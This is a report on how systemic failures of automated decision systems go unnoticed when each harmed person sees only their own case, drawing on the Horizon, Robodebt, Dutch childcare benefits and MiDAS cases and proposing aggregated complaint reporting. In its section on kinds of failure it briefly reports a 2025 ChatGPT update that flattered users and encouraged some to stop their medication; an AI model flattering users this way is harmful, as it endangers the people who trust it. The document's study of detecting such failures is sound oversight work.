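# Detecting systemic failures of deployed AI when each harmed person sees only their own case

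## Why each person sees only one case

Banks, insurers, employers, hospitals and public agencies use automated systems to decide, or help staff decide, who gets a loan, which job applications a recruiter reads, or which benefit claims an investigator examines. Some of these systems use machine learning and others use hand-written rules. Either kind can contain a fault, which produces the same wrong answer for everyone whose case triggers it, for as long as the system runs. The people affected mostly don't know one another. Each sees only their own result and has to work out alone whether it was wrong, who was responsible, and whether complaining is worth the trouble.

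The *deployer* is the organisation that uses an automated system on people, whether or not it built the system. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model from a vendor, for example, is the deployer of that model. A *systemic failure* is one fault in a system that recurs across many cases. If benefits software reads every fortnightly wage as a weekly one, it doubles the apparent income of everybody whose employer pays fortnightly. To each claimant, this looks exactly like a single error, such as a clerk mistyping one wage. *Dispersed harm* is harm spread over many people who have no contact with one another and cannot compare outcomes. Unlike passengers in a train crash, claimants whose benefits are miscalculated do not know at once that it happened to others too.

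A *report* is one person's account of a bad experience with a named system, made through a complaint, an appeal or a form. The *reporting rate* is the share of harmed people who file one. The *reference population* is everyone on whom the deployer used the system. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of all the applicants for a loan and all the patients prescribed a certain drug. The reference population is needed to turn a count of reports into a rate, because a hundred reports after a thousand decisions mean something very different from a hundred after a million. *Ground truth* is the correct outcome of a case, used to judge the system's output.

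### Who holds which information

The person a decision is about often knows the relevant facts. Claimants know what they earned and where they were living, but they don't see anyone else's result. Dai and colleagues point out that people may not know whether their own experience was a problem that deserves redress until someone compares it with other people's experiences. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) note in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that one person's bad experience does not by itself imply that the system is at fault. An official who reads a single complaint therefore has no particular reason to look further.

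The deployer, by contrast, has a record of every decision, but the record usually doesn't show which decisions were wrong. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. An agency that flags two claims as fraudulent records them the same way, even if one came from an honest claimant with untidy paperwork. Corrections come one at a time, and only for cases that someone reopens through an appeal or a later check. When several banks use the same model, each has records only for its own customers.

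In *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*, Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how agencies that police advertising have relied heavily on complaints. These tended to come from bystanders with some expertise, such as a financial adviser who spots a fraudulent tax scheme or a teacher who worries what an advertisement will do to a teenager. That worked while every reader of a newspaper saw the same page. Once a platform picks advertisements for each reader, the adviser never sees the one aimed at people in debt and cannot complain on their behalf. They call this loss of shared context *epistemic fragmentation*.

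The idea applies only partly to automated decisions. Banks sent refusal letters privately long before lending was automated, so the isolation is not new, but the same error can now be repeated on a much larger scale. A careless loan officer's mistakes stay on one desk, where a colleague may notice them, whereas a coding error affects cases at every branch at once, with only a few at each.

### An example with 200,000 decisions

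Suppose a public agency makes 200,000 decisions a year with an automated system, and 2% of them are wrong, harming 4,000 people. If 5% of those people complain, the agency receives 200 complaints a year about real errors. If it has 50 local offices, each office receives about one every three months.

An office might handle 4,000 decisions, get 80 of them wrong, and receive four letters of complaint. Whoever answered the first letter may have moved to another job before the second arrives, and the two letters probably describe the problem in different words. Each gets a polite, separate reply. Even a conscientious manager could have no idea that the letters are connected.

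The four letters arrive alongside complaints about decisions that were correct. If only 1% of the 196,000 people with correct decisions complain, that adds 1,960 complaints, and fewer than one complaint in ten concerns a real error. A manager who has learned from experience that most complaints are unfounded is right, but that belief will mislead them here.

Adding up the letters at headquarters helps only to a limited extent, because the agency doesn't know what share of harmed people complain. In the example, 4,000 people are harmed (an error rate of 2%) and 5% of them complain, which produces 200 well-founded complaints. The agency would receive the same number if 400 people were harmed (0.2%) and 50% complained, or if 20,000 were harmed (10%) and 1% complained. In practice, the reporting rate also differs from one group of people to another.

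### From injury to complaint

Why would only 5% complain? The standard account of what happens before a complaint comes from the sociology of law. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) divides the path into three steps. *Naming* is recognising that an experience was harmful. *Blaming* is attributing the harm to the fault of another person or organisation, and believing that something might be done about it. *Claiming* is taking the grievance to whoever seems responsible and asking for a remedy. The paper's running example is asbestosis. Shipyard workers had long taken it for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath. They named the injury when they began to see the breathlessness as a problem, blamed when they held the employer or the manufacturer responsible, and claimed when they asked for compensation.

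Felstiner and colleagues held that only a small fraction of injurious experiences become disputes, and that most of the rest drop out before reaching any institution, because people don't notice the injury, don't blame anyone for it, or complain only to friends and family.

In the example, a reporting rate of 5% could arise if 40% of the 4,000 name the injury, half of those blame someone else for it, and a quarter of those claim. That leaves 1,600 people, then 800, then 200. These fractions are invented to illustrate how people drop out at each stage. If the agency built a much better complaints form that doubled the last fraction, complaints would rise to 400, but the 2,400 people who never realised that anything had gone wrong would still not complain. Felstiner and colleagues made a similar objection to the "access to justice" reforms of their day, which helped people who already had a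 dispute and so risked widening the gap between them and everyone else.

People often don't know that a system decided their case, and this can stop them at any of the three steps. In Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) of 4,073 US adults, 52% believed that financial companies use AI to approve or reject credit and loan applications, but only 16% said they had personally encountered an automated credit decision. Another 23% had encountered no AI in their dealings with a financial company, as far as they knew, and 16% were unsure. Some of the gap between belief and experience exists because not everybody applies for credit, but Consumer Reports also thinks AI has probably played a bigger part in people's finances than they realize. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) lists assessing eligibility for welfare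 benefits among the uses of AI that are already in place but get little public discussion. In that survey, 18% of people knew of this use, while 93% had heard of driverless cars, according to National Technology News' *72% of UK public say new laws would ‘boost comfort’ with AI*.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to tell people about "the existence of automated decision-making", according to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025). But the regulation's central rule on such decisions applies only to those based solely on automated processing. Much real automation supplements a human's judgment, and according to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) it appears to fall outside that rule.

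Someone who knows about the system may trust it too much to recognize that it harmed them. People often see technology as more objective than a human official and so, according to *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), may not consider that the decision could be wrong. Someone who doesn't know about the system will look for a human explanation, such as a rude clerk or a late form. If they complain, their letter will be about the clerk and won't mention the system, so anyone who later searches the files for complaints about the system won't find it.

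Self-blame also keeps people from recognizing and reporting harm. Drawing on the psychology of their time, Felstiner and colleagues concluded that people who blame themselves for an experience are less likely to see it as an injury and, if they do, less likely to voice a grievance. In *The Design of Everyday Things*, the design researcher Don Norman describes an example from a computer company that had asked him to evaluate a new product. Pressing Return where the product required Enter destroyed the last few minutes' work, and Norman did this repeatedly. The designer told him that nobody else had ever complained, although the company's own employees had used the system for months. Norman and the designer then asked the employees, who said they often made the same mistake. They had been encouraged to report every problem, and they did so when the system stopped or behaved strangely, but they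 blamed themselves for this error because they had been told which key to press. Norman calls the result a "conspiracy of silence", in which everyone has the same trouble and each person hides it.

People may not always react this way. In research by the marketing scholar Gizem Yalcin and several co-authors, customers who got bad news blamed the decision-maker, whether it was a person or an algorithm. Puntoni, one of the co-authors, describes the result in Knowledge at Wharton's *How do customers feel about algorithms*. However, *Why Always Me?* (Arlinghaus, Schedler and Maier, 2025) found that job applicants blamed themselves more after rejection by a human than after rejection by an algorithm, by a little under half a standard deviation.

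These findings are compatible. Norman's employees were operating the machine themselves and could have followed the instructions better. The British sub-postmasters also operated the Horizon accounting software, which showed shortfalls that did not exist, whereas Yalcin's customers only received a decision. Self-blame is probably worst when people took part in the process, by typing the figures or filling in the form. The applicants' results also suggest that hiding the system's role makes self-blame worse, because people who wrongly believe that a human read their application will tend to take the rejection more personally. But applicants who knew an algorithm had rejected them often still treated the decision as correct, explaining it more kindly as an impersonal mismatch, for example that they would suit a different task better.

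A single public case can undo much of this isolation at once. Felstiner and colleagues describe a Chicago woman who said on television that she had won damages after police strip-searched her over a routine traffic citation. Hundreds of women then telephoned the station with similar stories. They already knew what had happened to them, but they learned from the broadcast that it had also happened to someone else and that she had won.

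### Four kinds of failure

How much this matters depends on the kind of error. Some errors affect everyone, some mainly affect one subgroup, some are rare and severe, and some can be seen only by comparing cases.

Errors that affect everyone are the easiest to catch, if people can recognise them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users to the point of encouraging some to stop taking their medication. Complaints spread on social media, and the company withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues observe that the fault suited social media unusually well because it seemed to affect all users and made for funny or alarming posts. A small random sample of conversations would also have contained it. But if a billing system overcharges every customer by 1%, customers who compare bills will find them consistent. Detecting that kind of uniform error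 requires checking against ground truth, in this case by recalculating the bills from the tariff.

A good average can hide a fault that falls on a *subgroup*, meaning people who share features such as region, age or type of claim. Suppose all 4,000 errors in the example fall on the 10,000 claimants with fortnightly pay. Their decisions are wrong 40% of the time, yet the agency can truthfully announce that its system is 98% accurate. A check of 100 random decisions would find about two errors and would not show what they had in common. To find the fault, someone has to sort the errors or reports by the relevant feature and compare the result with the reference population. Here, claimants with fortnightly pay make up 5% of that population but send in all the well-founded complaints. Dai and colleagues stress that people may not know beforehand which subgroup to look at. Social media is also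 an unreliable way to catch a fault that affects a small share of users and does not make a good post.

Rare, severe errors are very hard to detect from one office's complaints or a random check. If one decision in 20,000 is disastrously wrong, the agency harms ten people a year. At a reporting rate of 5%, it hears from one of them every two years on average, and any given office hears from one about once a century. Checking 1,000 random decisions gives about a 5% chance of including even one such case. The remedy is to pool reports from as many places as possible and to investigate after only a handful. US health agencies do this for vaccines. They collect reports of ill effects from the whole country and look for any that turn up more often than the background rate would predict, as inflammation of the heart muscle did after COVID-19 vaccination.

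Finally, some errors are impossible to find in any single case. Most applicants for a job are rejected, and a rejection from a biased screening system looks like any other. Someone whom a platform never showed a job advertisement also sees nothing unusual. Milano and colleagues regard such harms, in which something is absent, as particularly hard to identify, and explaining each individual result would not expose them. A single case may not even have a ground truth, since a fair system might have rejected the same applicant. The fault exists only as a difference between the rates at which similar people succeed, so finding it requires either the deployer's records for many people or an outside test with matched applications.

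One fault can belong to more than one of these kinds. Milano and Prunkl's *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* discusses a US health-care algorithm that systematically gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients. The algorithm used a year's health-care costs as a stand-in for illness, and Black patients had used less health care. The error affected a subgroup, and only someone who could compare the scores of equally sick people could see it. The patients could not make that comparison, and they did not know that an algorithm was scoring them.

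## How long past failures took to find, and what revealed them

Inquiries, auditors and courts have reconstructed four systemic failures in enough detail to show when the first warning appeared and who had it. In Britain, the Post Office blamed the people who ran its branches for losses that existed only in its accounting software. Australia's welfare department demanded repayment of debts it had calculated by averaging people's incomes. The Dutch tax authority took back childcare benefits from parents it wrongly treated as fraudsters, and Michigan's unemployment agency used software to determine that people had lied. It took from about 18 months to ten years for someone to connect the complaints publicly, and official confirmation took longer.

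### The Post Office's Horizon system

Sub-postmasters run local post offices under contract, often inside their own shops. From about September 1999, the Post Office installed Horizon, a sales and accounting system from a company that later became part of Fujitsu, in every branch. As the High Court judge Peter Fraser explained in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), Horizon began with the cash and stock in the branch at the start of each four- or five-week trading period, recorded every transaction, and calculated what should be left at the end. The sub-postmaster then counted what was actually there. If a bug lost the record of a cash withdrawal, or entered a customer's payment twice, Horizon's figure was too high and the branch appeared to be short of money.

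The Post Office then demanded the difference. According to Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.3) "Common Issues"*, its position was that the sub-postmaster had caused any shortfall Horizon showed, through mistake or dishonesty, and had to pay unless they could prove otherwise. Sub-postmasters could hardly prove this, because Fujitsu held most of the technical records. Trying to correct the accounts could also increase the shortfall. In the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020), the former sub-postmaster Wendy Buffrey said she found an £18,000 loss, followed the recommended steps, and saw it double.

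The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) estimated that the compensation schemes had about 10,000 eligible claimants and that courts across the United Kingdom had convicted about 1,000 people on evidence from Horizon. According to their families, 13 people took their own lives because of Horizon.

Some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the rollout that Horizon could produce false losses and gains. Sub-postmasters began to complain almost as soon as they had the system. The inquiry concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, also knew or should have known about the false figures, yet for practical purposes the organisation maintained that the data was always accurate. From the beginning, some engineers knew about bugs while branches had shortfalls they could not explain, and neither group could see the other's information.

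Fujitsu had a filing system for recognising when separate complaints shared a cause. When a problem reached its support team, staff opened an incident record, known as a PEAK. If the problem was new, they also wrote an entry in the Known Error Log, and the records of later incidents referred back to that entry. Counting those incidents could give a rough idea of how often a fault had recurred, though the count would have been too low because both sets of records were incomplete, as the expert witnesses agreed. Still, in February 2006 the Fujitsu engineer Anne Chambers wrote that one problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks".

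The sub-postmasters at those sites did not learn this. Fraser found that Fujitsu staff routinely mentioned known bugs in these records without telling the person who had reported the trouble, and sometimes debated whether to tell them. In some records, staff ruled out user error in the text but then closed the case under a misleading code. Anyone who later tallied the codes would have undercounted the software faults.

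The Post Office's own figures pointed to a fault in Horizon. Branches sold lottery tickets on a terminal belonging to the lottery company, Camelot, and those sales did not transfer automatically to Horizon. When the two systems disagreed, the Post Office sent the branch a correction. Lottery corrections came to £22.8 million in 2007 and were still £4.5 million in 2011. In 2012 the Post Office introduced an automatic feed, and the total fell below £1 million. Fraser concluded that the feed fixed a deficiency in Horizon and had nothing to do with careless sub-postmasters. But a manager who looked at only one branch's corrections would have put them down to poor paperwork at that branch.

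#### Whether sub-postmasters heard that they were the only ones

Many sub-postmasters remember being told that nobody else had the problem. Buffrey told the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee that investigators said this in her interview and concluded that she had to be responsible. Martin Griffiths, who ran a branch in Ellesmere Port, sought help from the helpdesk for about four years, and his family say the helpdesk made him feel that he was the only one. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry says many postmasters who contacted the helpdesk made the same complaint. Griffiths's sister tried to tell him about other people with unexplained shortfalls, but by then he was too depressed to respond. He died in 2013 after walking in front of a bus.

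There is good evidence that both the helpdesk and the investigators often left sub-postmasters with this impression. It is less clear whether anyone instructed staff to create it. The inquiry's first volume covers suffering and compensation and makes no findings about exactly what happened in individual cases. In the introduction to his earlier judgment, Fraser recorded the statement as something the claimants believed. The inquiry's remaining volumes will cover the history from Horizon's beginnings onwards, but in July 2026 they were still some months from completion (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*).

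The statement was false, whoever made it, and the Post Office had reason to know that. When Alan Bates, a sub-postmaster in Llandudno, disputed a loss, the company eventually replied that it had needed "a consistent approach for all such cases". In a passage of the judgment that appears in *Post Office Group Litigation*, a document in the inquiry's evidence, the court concluded from this reply that there were other cases.

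Professionals who saw only one case were also misled. Before the trial of Noel Thomas, a sub-postmaster on Anglesey, the accountant Mark Jenner wrote that if Horizon had a flaw he would expect all 14,000 branches to raise issues, "and not only a handful". His conclusion was tentative, since he also asked to inspect the branch's terminal, but his reasoning was wrong because a flaw need not affect every branch. A bug that strikes five of 14,000 branches each week causes 260 incidents a year, yet at least 98% of branches see nothing. Jenner also had no way of knowing how many branches had complained. The theft charge was later dropped, but Thomas pleaded guilty to false accounting and spent his sixtieth birthday in prison.

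#### From seven cases to 555

*Bankruptcy, prosecution and disrupted livelihoods* (Thomson, 2009), the source of Jenner's remark, was the first article to report the cases together. It presented the results of a six-month investigation for the trade magazine Computer Weekly, which had found seven sub-postmasters with losses they could not explain. None had firm evidence against the software. Some had found each other through the courts. Lee Castleton, whom the Post Office sued over £27,000, had obtained an email from Alan Brown in Falkirk, who had one screen showing a £4 gain and another showing a £13,000 loss on the same stock. Jo Hamilton, in Hampshire, "thought it was somehow my fault" until other sub-postmasters got in touch after her conviction. The publicity that humiliated these people also made it possible to find them, much as the television broadcast did for the women whom the Chicago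 police had strip-searched.

The Post Office told Thomson that it had received no complaints from postmasters, but the same article quoted the Post Office's replies to several of them. It had admitted to Amar Bajaj's MP that branches "may experience very occasional failures", and it had written off £1,041.86 for Bates without giving a reason.

In November 2009, about 30 former sub-postmasters held a first meeting in the village hall at Fenny Compton in Warwickshire. They became the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance, which Bates led. MPs could support the group and lawyers could eventually represent it, but its members still lacked evidence because each had seen only a small part of Horizon. Castleton had gone to court alone, without a lawyer or an expert witness, and was left owing £321,000 in costs. Few people would bring in a forensic accountant over a disputed £76.09, but a sub-postmaster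 in Lepton did because they were worried about their reputation. The Post Office's everyday records indicated that the sub-postmaster had reversed the transaction, but the full audit data showed that they had not.

By 2016 the alliance had enough people for a group action, and their lawyers advertised for more. About 555 claimants eventually sued together. The Post Office argued that their cases had no common theme and tried to keep the Known Error Log out of the case. When the claimants asked for the log by name in April 2016, the Post Office's solicitors first questioned whether it existed, then called it irrelevant, and later argued that it was outside the Post Office's control. Relying on what Fujitsu had said, the Post Office's barrister told the court that the log covered matters such as a printer that worked if you kicked it on the left-hand side. Fraser found that the Post Office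 had a contractual right to the log and that the barrister's description was "not remotely accurate".

The dispute changed once the expert witnesses could read the log. The claimants' expert, Jason Coyne, and a team reviewed about 7,500 log entries and incident records. The Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, looked at far fewer and still accepted that there were 11 bugs. About 5,000 more log entries turned up after the trial. In December 2019 Fraser ruled that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was not robust and that the robustness of its successor was questionable.

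The Post Office had passed up earlier chances to find out. In July 2016 its chief executive, Paula Vennells, asked for a point-by-point report on a blogger's claims about Horizon. Another executive, Rob Houghton, ordered an urgent review and then, the same day, told a colleague to "stand down". Redactions in the emails hide the reason, and Fraser could think of no justifiable one. That month the board also approved a strategy document that described the company's IT as not fit for purpose.

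Computer Weekly reported that, during the litigation, Post Office director Angela van den Bogerd admitted the company could have told sub-postmasters about errors but had not. It also reported that sub-postmasters still did not know about errors in the live system nine months after the case was settled for £58 million.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. A claimant's entitlement depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often gave only a total for the year. The scheme divided that total by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight. Suppose someone is out of work and on benefits for six months, then earns A$26,000 in the next six. Averaging assigns A$1,000 of wages to every fortnight of the year, including those without work, which makes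 the person appear to have been overpaid. The method was accurate for people with steady wages all year, so the errors affected people with irregular work.

Each person got a letter saying that the tax office's figure for their income differed from what they had declared, and asking them to check it online. Many could not tell from the letter that the department had averaged their income. To disprove the result, they had to find payslips from years earlier, and if they didn't, the department could treat the average as their actual income. Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy approved a settlement in 2021 and found that the department had raised at least A$1.76 billion in invalid debts against about 433,000 people, of whom about 381,000 had paid something.

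Lawyers in the Department of Social Services gave the first warning about Robodebt in December 2014, before the scheme had harmed anyone. They advised that its proposed method of calculating debts might be inconsistent with social security law, according to the 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The proposal that ministers considered in early 2015 nevertheless indicated that no change to the law was necessary.

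People began connecting the cases soon after the department stopped having staff check each one, in the second half of 2016. By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many disputed debts, and volunteers had set up a website, #NotMyDebt, to collect people's accounts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and, in April 2017, recommended clearer letters and more help for claimants, but the published report left open whether averaging was lawful. Speaking out also carried a risk. Holmes found that the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, had abused power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

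Meanwhile, claimants were winning at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that the department had to prove a debt and had not done so, because an average was not evidence of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. His reasoning applied to every debt based on averaging, and he repeated it in other cases that year.

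These rulings did not stop the scheme because the tribunal's first level decided only the debt in front of it. It did not publish its decisions, and they did not bind the department in anyone else's case. The department could have appealed to the second level, which did publish its decisions, but a loss there would have been much more damaging than an unpublished one, and it left Carney's rulings alone. It could then cancel or recalculate one person's debt and keep using averaging for everyone else, and the next claimant's adviser could not look up the ruling.

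Victoria Legal Aid challenged Robodebt in the Federal Court, where a ruling would be public. It brought a case for Madeleine Masterton in early 2019, but the government withdrew her debt, which left the court with little to decide. It then brought another for Deanna Amato. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was invalid and announced that it would stop relying on income averaging alone. By then, the fault had been public knowledge for nearly three years. Correcting it required a decision that applied to more than one person, which collecting more complaints would probably not have produced.

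### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. For years the authority read the law as all or nothing. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove they had paid a few hundred euros of their own share might have to return all of it. Officials who suspected fraud could also stop the benefit for a whole group of families. In 2014 they stopped it for several hundred customers of one childminding agency in Eindhoven because they had doubts about the agency.

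The authority's way of choosing whom to check was also flawed. From 2013 it used a risk model that learned from past cases and scored each application, and staff examined those with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality, and that this was discriminatory. The model affected who had to face the all-or-nothing rule, but it did not set the rule, and the Eindhoven families came under suspicion through their agency rather than through the model.

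Parents received letters asking for more evidence, often without learning which document was missing. Some who asked for their files got pages that officials had blacked out. If the authority labelled a parent's conduct intentional or grossly negligent, it could refuse a payment plan. A parent in this position had good reason to believe that a form had been lost.

The Dutch courts made things worse. Parents generally lost their cases, whereas Australian claimants had won rulings, though these changed nothing for anyone else. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, so each judgment against a parent became a reason to reject the next parent's case.

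Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the Eindhoven agency, was unusually well placed to see the pattern because many affected families brought her nearly identical letters. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published an investigation into 232 of these families and called for compensation. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the tax authority, had reached much the same conclusion in a memo that March. The authority did not act on her advice, and parliament did not learn of the memo until 2020.

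Journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws and the MPs Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten spent the next two years extracting documents. An official committee confirmed in November 2019 that the authority had treated the Eindhoven families with institutional bias. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), and the government resigned the following month. An early estimate was that about 26,000 parents were affected, but the authorities have since recognised more than 30,000, partly by searching for people the first count had missed.

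### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The system compared benefit claims, some of them years old, with the wages that employers had reported. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS could spread the total evenly across the weeks. Someone who lost a job in the middle of a quarter and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned wages while claiming. Australia's government made almost the same error with Robodebt about two years later.

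MiDAS then sent the person a questionnaire, with questions including whether they had intentionally given false information. It often went to an online account that the person no longer checked because their benefits had ended. If the person didn't reply within about ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud without any employee looking at the case. The agency demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Many people first learned of the accusation when the money was deducted.

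Robert Charette reported the state's eventual review of these findings in the magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2018. MiDAS had made 40,195 fraud findings by itself between October 2013 and August 2015, and 85% were wrong. Employees had played some part in another 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. In total, roughly 44,000 findings were false. Human involvement seems to have reduced the error rate, although the cases that reached an employee may have differed from the rest.

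The agency had the evidence early on, but it was scattered. Lawyers for the accused were winning appeals, one client at a time. The fund that received the agency's penalties also grew from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. That growth could have meant that the new system was catching far more fraud or that it was reporting fraud where there was none. The agency could have found out which by having someone reread a hundred files.

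Lawyers connected the cases when a legal clinic at the University of Michigan and several other advice organisations saw the same questionnaire and the same missing evidence in client after client. In April 2015 a group of claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court. The agency stopped fully automatic findings that August. In December 2016 it published a first review of 22,427 automatic findings, which put the error rate at 93%.

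### Where the knowledge was

Only the Dutch system, of the four, included a learned model, and even there much of the damage came from a legal rule that officials applied. Horizon was ordinary accounting software with bugs. Robodebt and MiDAS applied fixed rules, and the errors described here came from averaging. The type of system makes no difference to the person who opens the letter, because they see a demand for money and nothing of anyone else's case.

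An investigator could learn much more from a single case in some of these failures than in others. Carney needed only one Robodebt file to see that the rule was wrong for everybody, because anyone can check the arithmetic of dividing annual income by 26. A single branch's accounts could not have exposed Horizon in this way, because its bugs were intermittent and finding them required Fujitsu's logs. The nationality indicator in the Dutch model was even harder for parents to detect. A parent with a high score might have warranted a check anyway, and only someone with access to the model or to many people's scores could tell that nationality was affecting who was checked.

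People with the power to raise an alarm knew about the flaws in Horizon and Robodebt before the first victims complained. In the Netherlands, the internal warning came after the Eindhoven families had been harmed, but more than two years before the authorities accepted it. Fujitsu's engineers and the Australian lawyers already knew what better statistics would have shown, but there was no route for their knowledge to reach the people paying the debts, and nobody had a duty to act on it. A count of complaints by an outside body could still have helped by making the denials harder to keep up.

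MiDAS looks closer to a case where nobody knew. The agency could have calculated the system's error rate at any time, but there is little sign that anyone did before the lawsuit. The American health-care algorithm that underrated Black patients' needs is a clearer example, since neither the hospitals nor the patients had made the comparison that exposed it. In cases like these, counting complaints or checking a sample of decisions could have been enough to reveal the fault.

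These four cases are also a biased sample. It excludes failures that nobody has found, some of which may already have lasted longer than Horizon. The victims in these cases faced prison or ruinous debts, which gave a few of them reason to fight for years. Someone who loses £30 to a billing error will not fight that long. Faults that a deployer catches in a week rarely get an inquiry, and even the British tax authority's wrongful suspension of child benefit in 2025, which surfaced within weeks, is much less well known than these four. We therefore can't infer much about the average failure from the delays below. Inquiries are also more likely when there is someone to blame, so failures that somebody knew about are probably less common than these cases suggest.

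The table counts delay from the first internal sign or the first harm, whichever came earlier. The Dutch figures are minimums, because the authority was already applying the all-or-nothing rule before 2014.

| Case | Kind of system | First internal sign | Who had it | What joined the cases | Delay until cases joined | Delay until official confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Ordinary software with bugs | Before the rollout in 1999 | Fujitsu employees | Computer Weekly article and first meeting, 2009 | About 10 years | About 20 years (judgment, December 2019) |
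| Robodebt | Fixed averaging rule | Legal advice, December 2014 | Department of Social Services | News coverage and #NotMyDebt, around January 2017 | About 2 years | About 5 years (court concession, November 2019) |
| Dutch childcare benefits | All-or-nothing legal rule, plus a learned risk model | Palmen's memo, March 2017 | Tax authority | One lawyer's clients and the Ombudsman's report, August 2017 | At least 3 years | At least 5 years (official committee, November 2019) |
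| MiDAS | Fixed rules, including averaging | Successful appeals and rising penalties, from about 2014 | Unemployment Insurance Agency | Legal clinics and a federal lawsuit, April 2015 | About 18 months | About 3 years (agency review, December 2016) |

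## Collecting complaints in a form that can be counted

Fujitsu's log linked separate Horizon complaints to a shared cause, but nobody was required to act, however many entries it contained. Dai and colleagues propose a more complete mechanism called *aggregated individual reporting*. It gathers reports about one system, combines them over time and ties the result to action.

People affected by a specific system report their individual experiences with it. The administrator of the reporting channel pools these reports as they arrive and uses them to describe how the system behaves. Certain results then commit the administrator to act. For example, a benefits agency might decide that if any type of claimant sends in more than twice its expected share of reports, staff will reread a hundred of those claimants' files within a month. Setting the rule beforehand helps because people can easily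 explain away a worrying number after they see it.

An ordinary complaints desk only collects reports. Horizon's log also aggregated them to some extent, but this led to no action. As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public mechanism in mainstream use that collected reports about an AI system, aggregated them and led to action.

### Who runs the channel

The company that operates a system is best placed to interpret reports about it. It knows when it released each update, has the records of everyone who didn't complain, and can fix the fault itself. The Post Office had all these advantages and used them badly. A company can also define the channel's scope so narrowly that it excludes awkward reports, ignore the results, or keep them private.

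A client that bought the system from a vendor can run the channel instead, as a hospital might for software its doctors use. The hospital can't rewrite the software, but it can press the vendor for changes, tell doctors when not to rely on the software, or cancel the contract. But it sees only its own doctors' reports, so a fault that appears twice a year in each of fifty hospitals will look trivial to all of them.

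An outside body, such as a regulator or a charity, has no product to defend. It can bring press attention or a lawsuit, but it often knows little beyond what people write in their reports. Unless the deployer publishes figures or must share them by law, the outside body may not even know how many people the system was used on. Funding is also a difficulty. Dai and colleagues note that foundations fund many outside audits and that the projects often disappear, as happened to UberCheats, a browser extension for checking whether delivery couriers had been underpaid.

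Who should collect complaints depends mostly on whether the deployer wants to know about failures. Michigan's unemployment agency could have discovered its error rate by running a competent complaint channel, but exposing the faults in Horizon required an outsider with a legal right to Fujitsu's records.

Administrators also have to decide who may report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists manufacturers, practitioners, users and anyone else affected as possibilities, and notes that some systems accept anonymous or confidential reports to encourage people to report. Confidential reports are usually better for automated decisions because nobody can look up the case behind an anonymous one, though a claimant who is afraid of the agency may prefer to be anonymous.

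### What a report has to contain

A letter that reads "your computer got my benefits wrong" might be true but nearly useless for finding a pattern. The table lists the information a report needs in order to be counted.

| Field | What it makes possible | What becomes impossible without it |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Grouping reports about the same software | Telling a new fault from an old one, or one vendor's fault from another's |
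| Dates of the decision and of the report | Lining up reports with updates and news coverage | Knowing whether errors rose or only complaints did |
| Decision | Comparing people who had the same kind of result | Choosing the right reference population |
| Claimed error | Grouping reports by fault | Distinguishing fifty people with one problem from fifty with different problems |
| Subgroup features | Comparing each group's share of reports with its share of the population | Finding a fault that falls mainly on one group |
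| Evidence, including a case number | Checking the claim and finding the deployer's record | Confirming that the system was wrong |

Subgroup features matter because they can reveal a fault even when most complaints are mistaken. Suppose again that all of the agency's errors fall on claimants with fortnightly pay, and that only 200 of the 2,160 complaints it receives are well founded. Those claimants make up 5% of the reference population but send 260 of the complaints, or 12%, including unfounded ones. Their *over-representation*, a subgroup's share of reports divided by its share of the reference population, is about 2.4. A manager who knows how often each complainant is paid can see that something is wrong before resolving any complaints. If the form doesn't record pay frequency, the manager can't distinguish these 260 complaints from the rest.

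The categories also have to match the deployer's records. A form with a "region" field doesn't help if the agency can count its claimants only by local office.

Most people can't fill in all of this. Claimants can't tell which version of the software handled their claim, and many don't know that software was involved. The form should therefore ask which organisation made the decision and what it got wrong, not whether an algorithm was responsible. With a case number, the administrator can look up the version, the date and many of the subgroup features in the deployer's records. The easiest way to collect the number is to print a reporting link in the decision letter that fills it in automatically.

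Optional questions work poorly because many people skip them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) shows that people gave their age in only 10% of the complaints the bureau received in 2025. Anyone checking whether older customers are over-represented has to assume that people who skipped the question are about as old as those who answered it.

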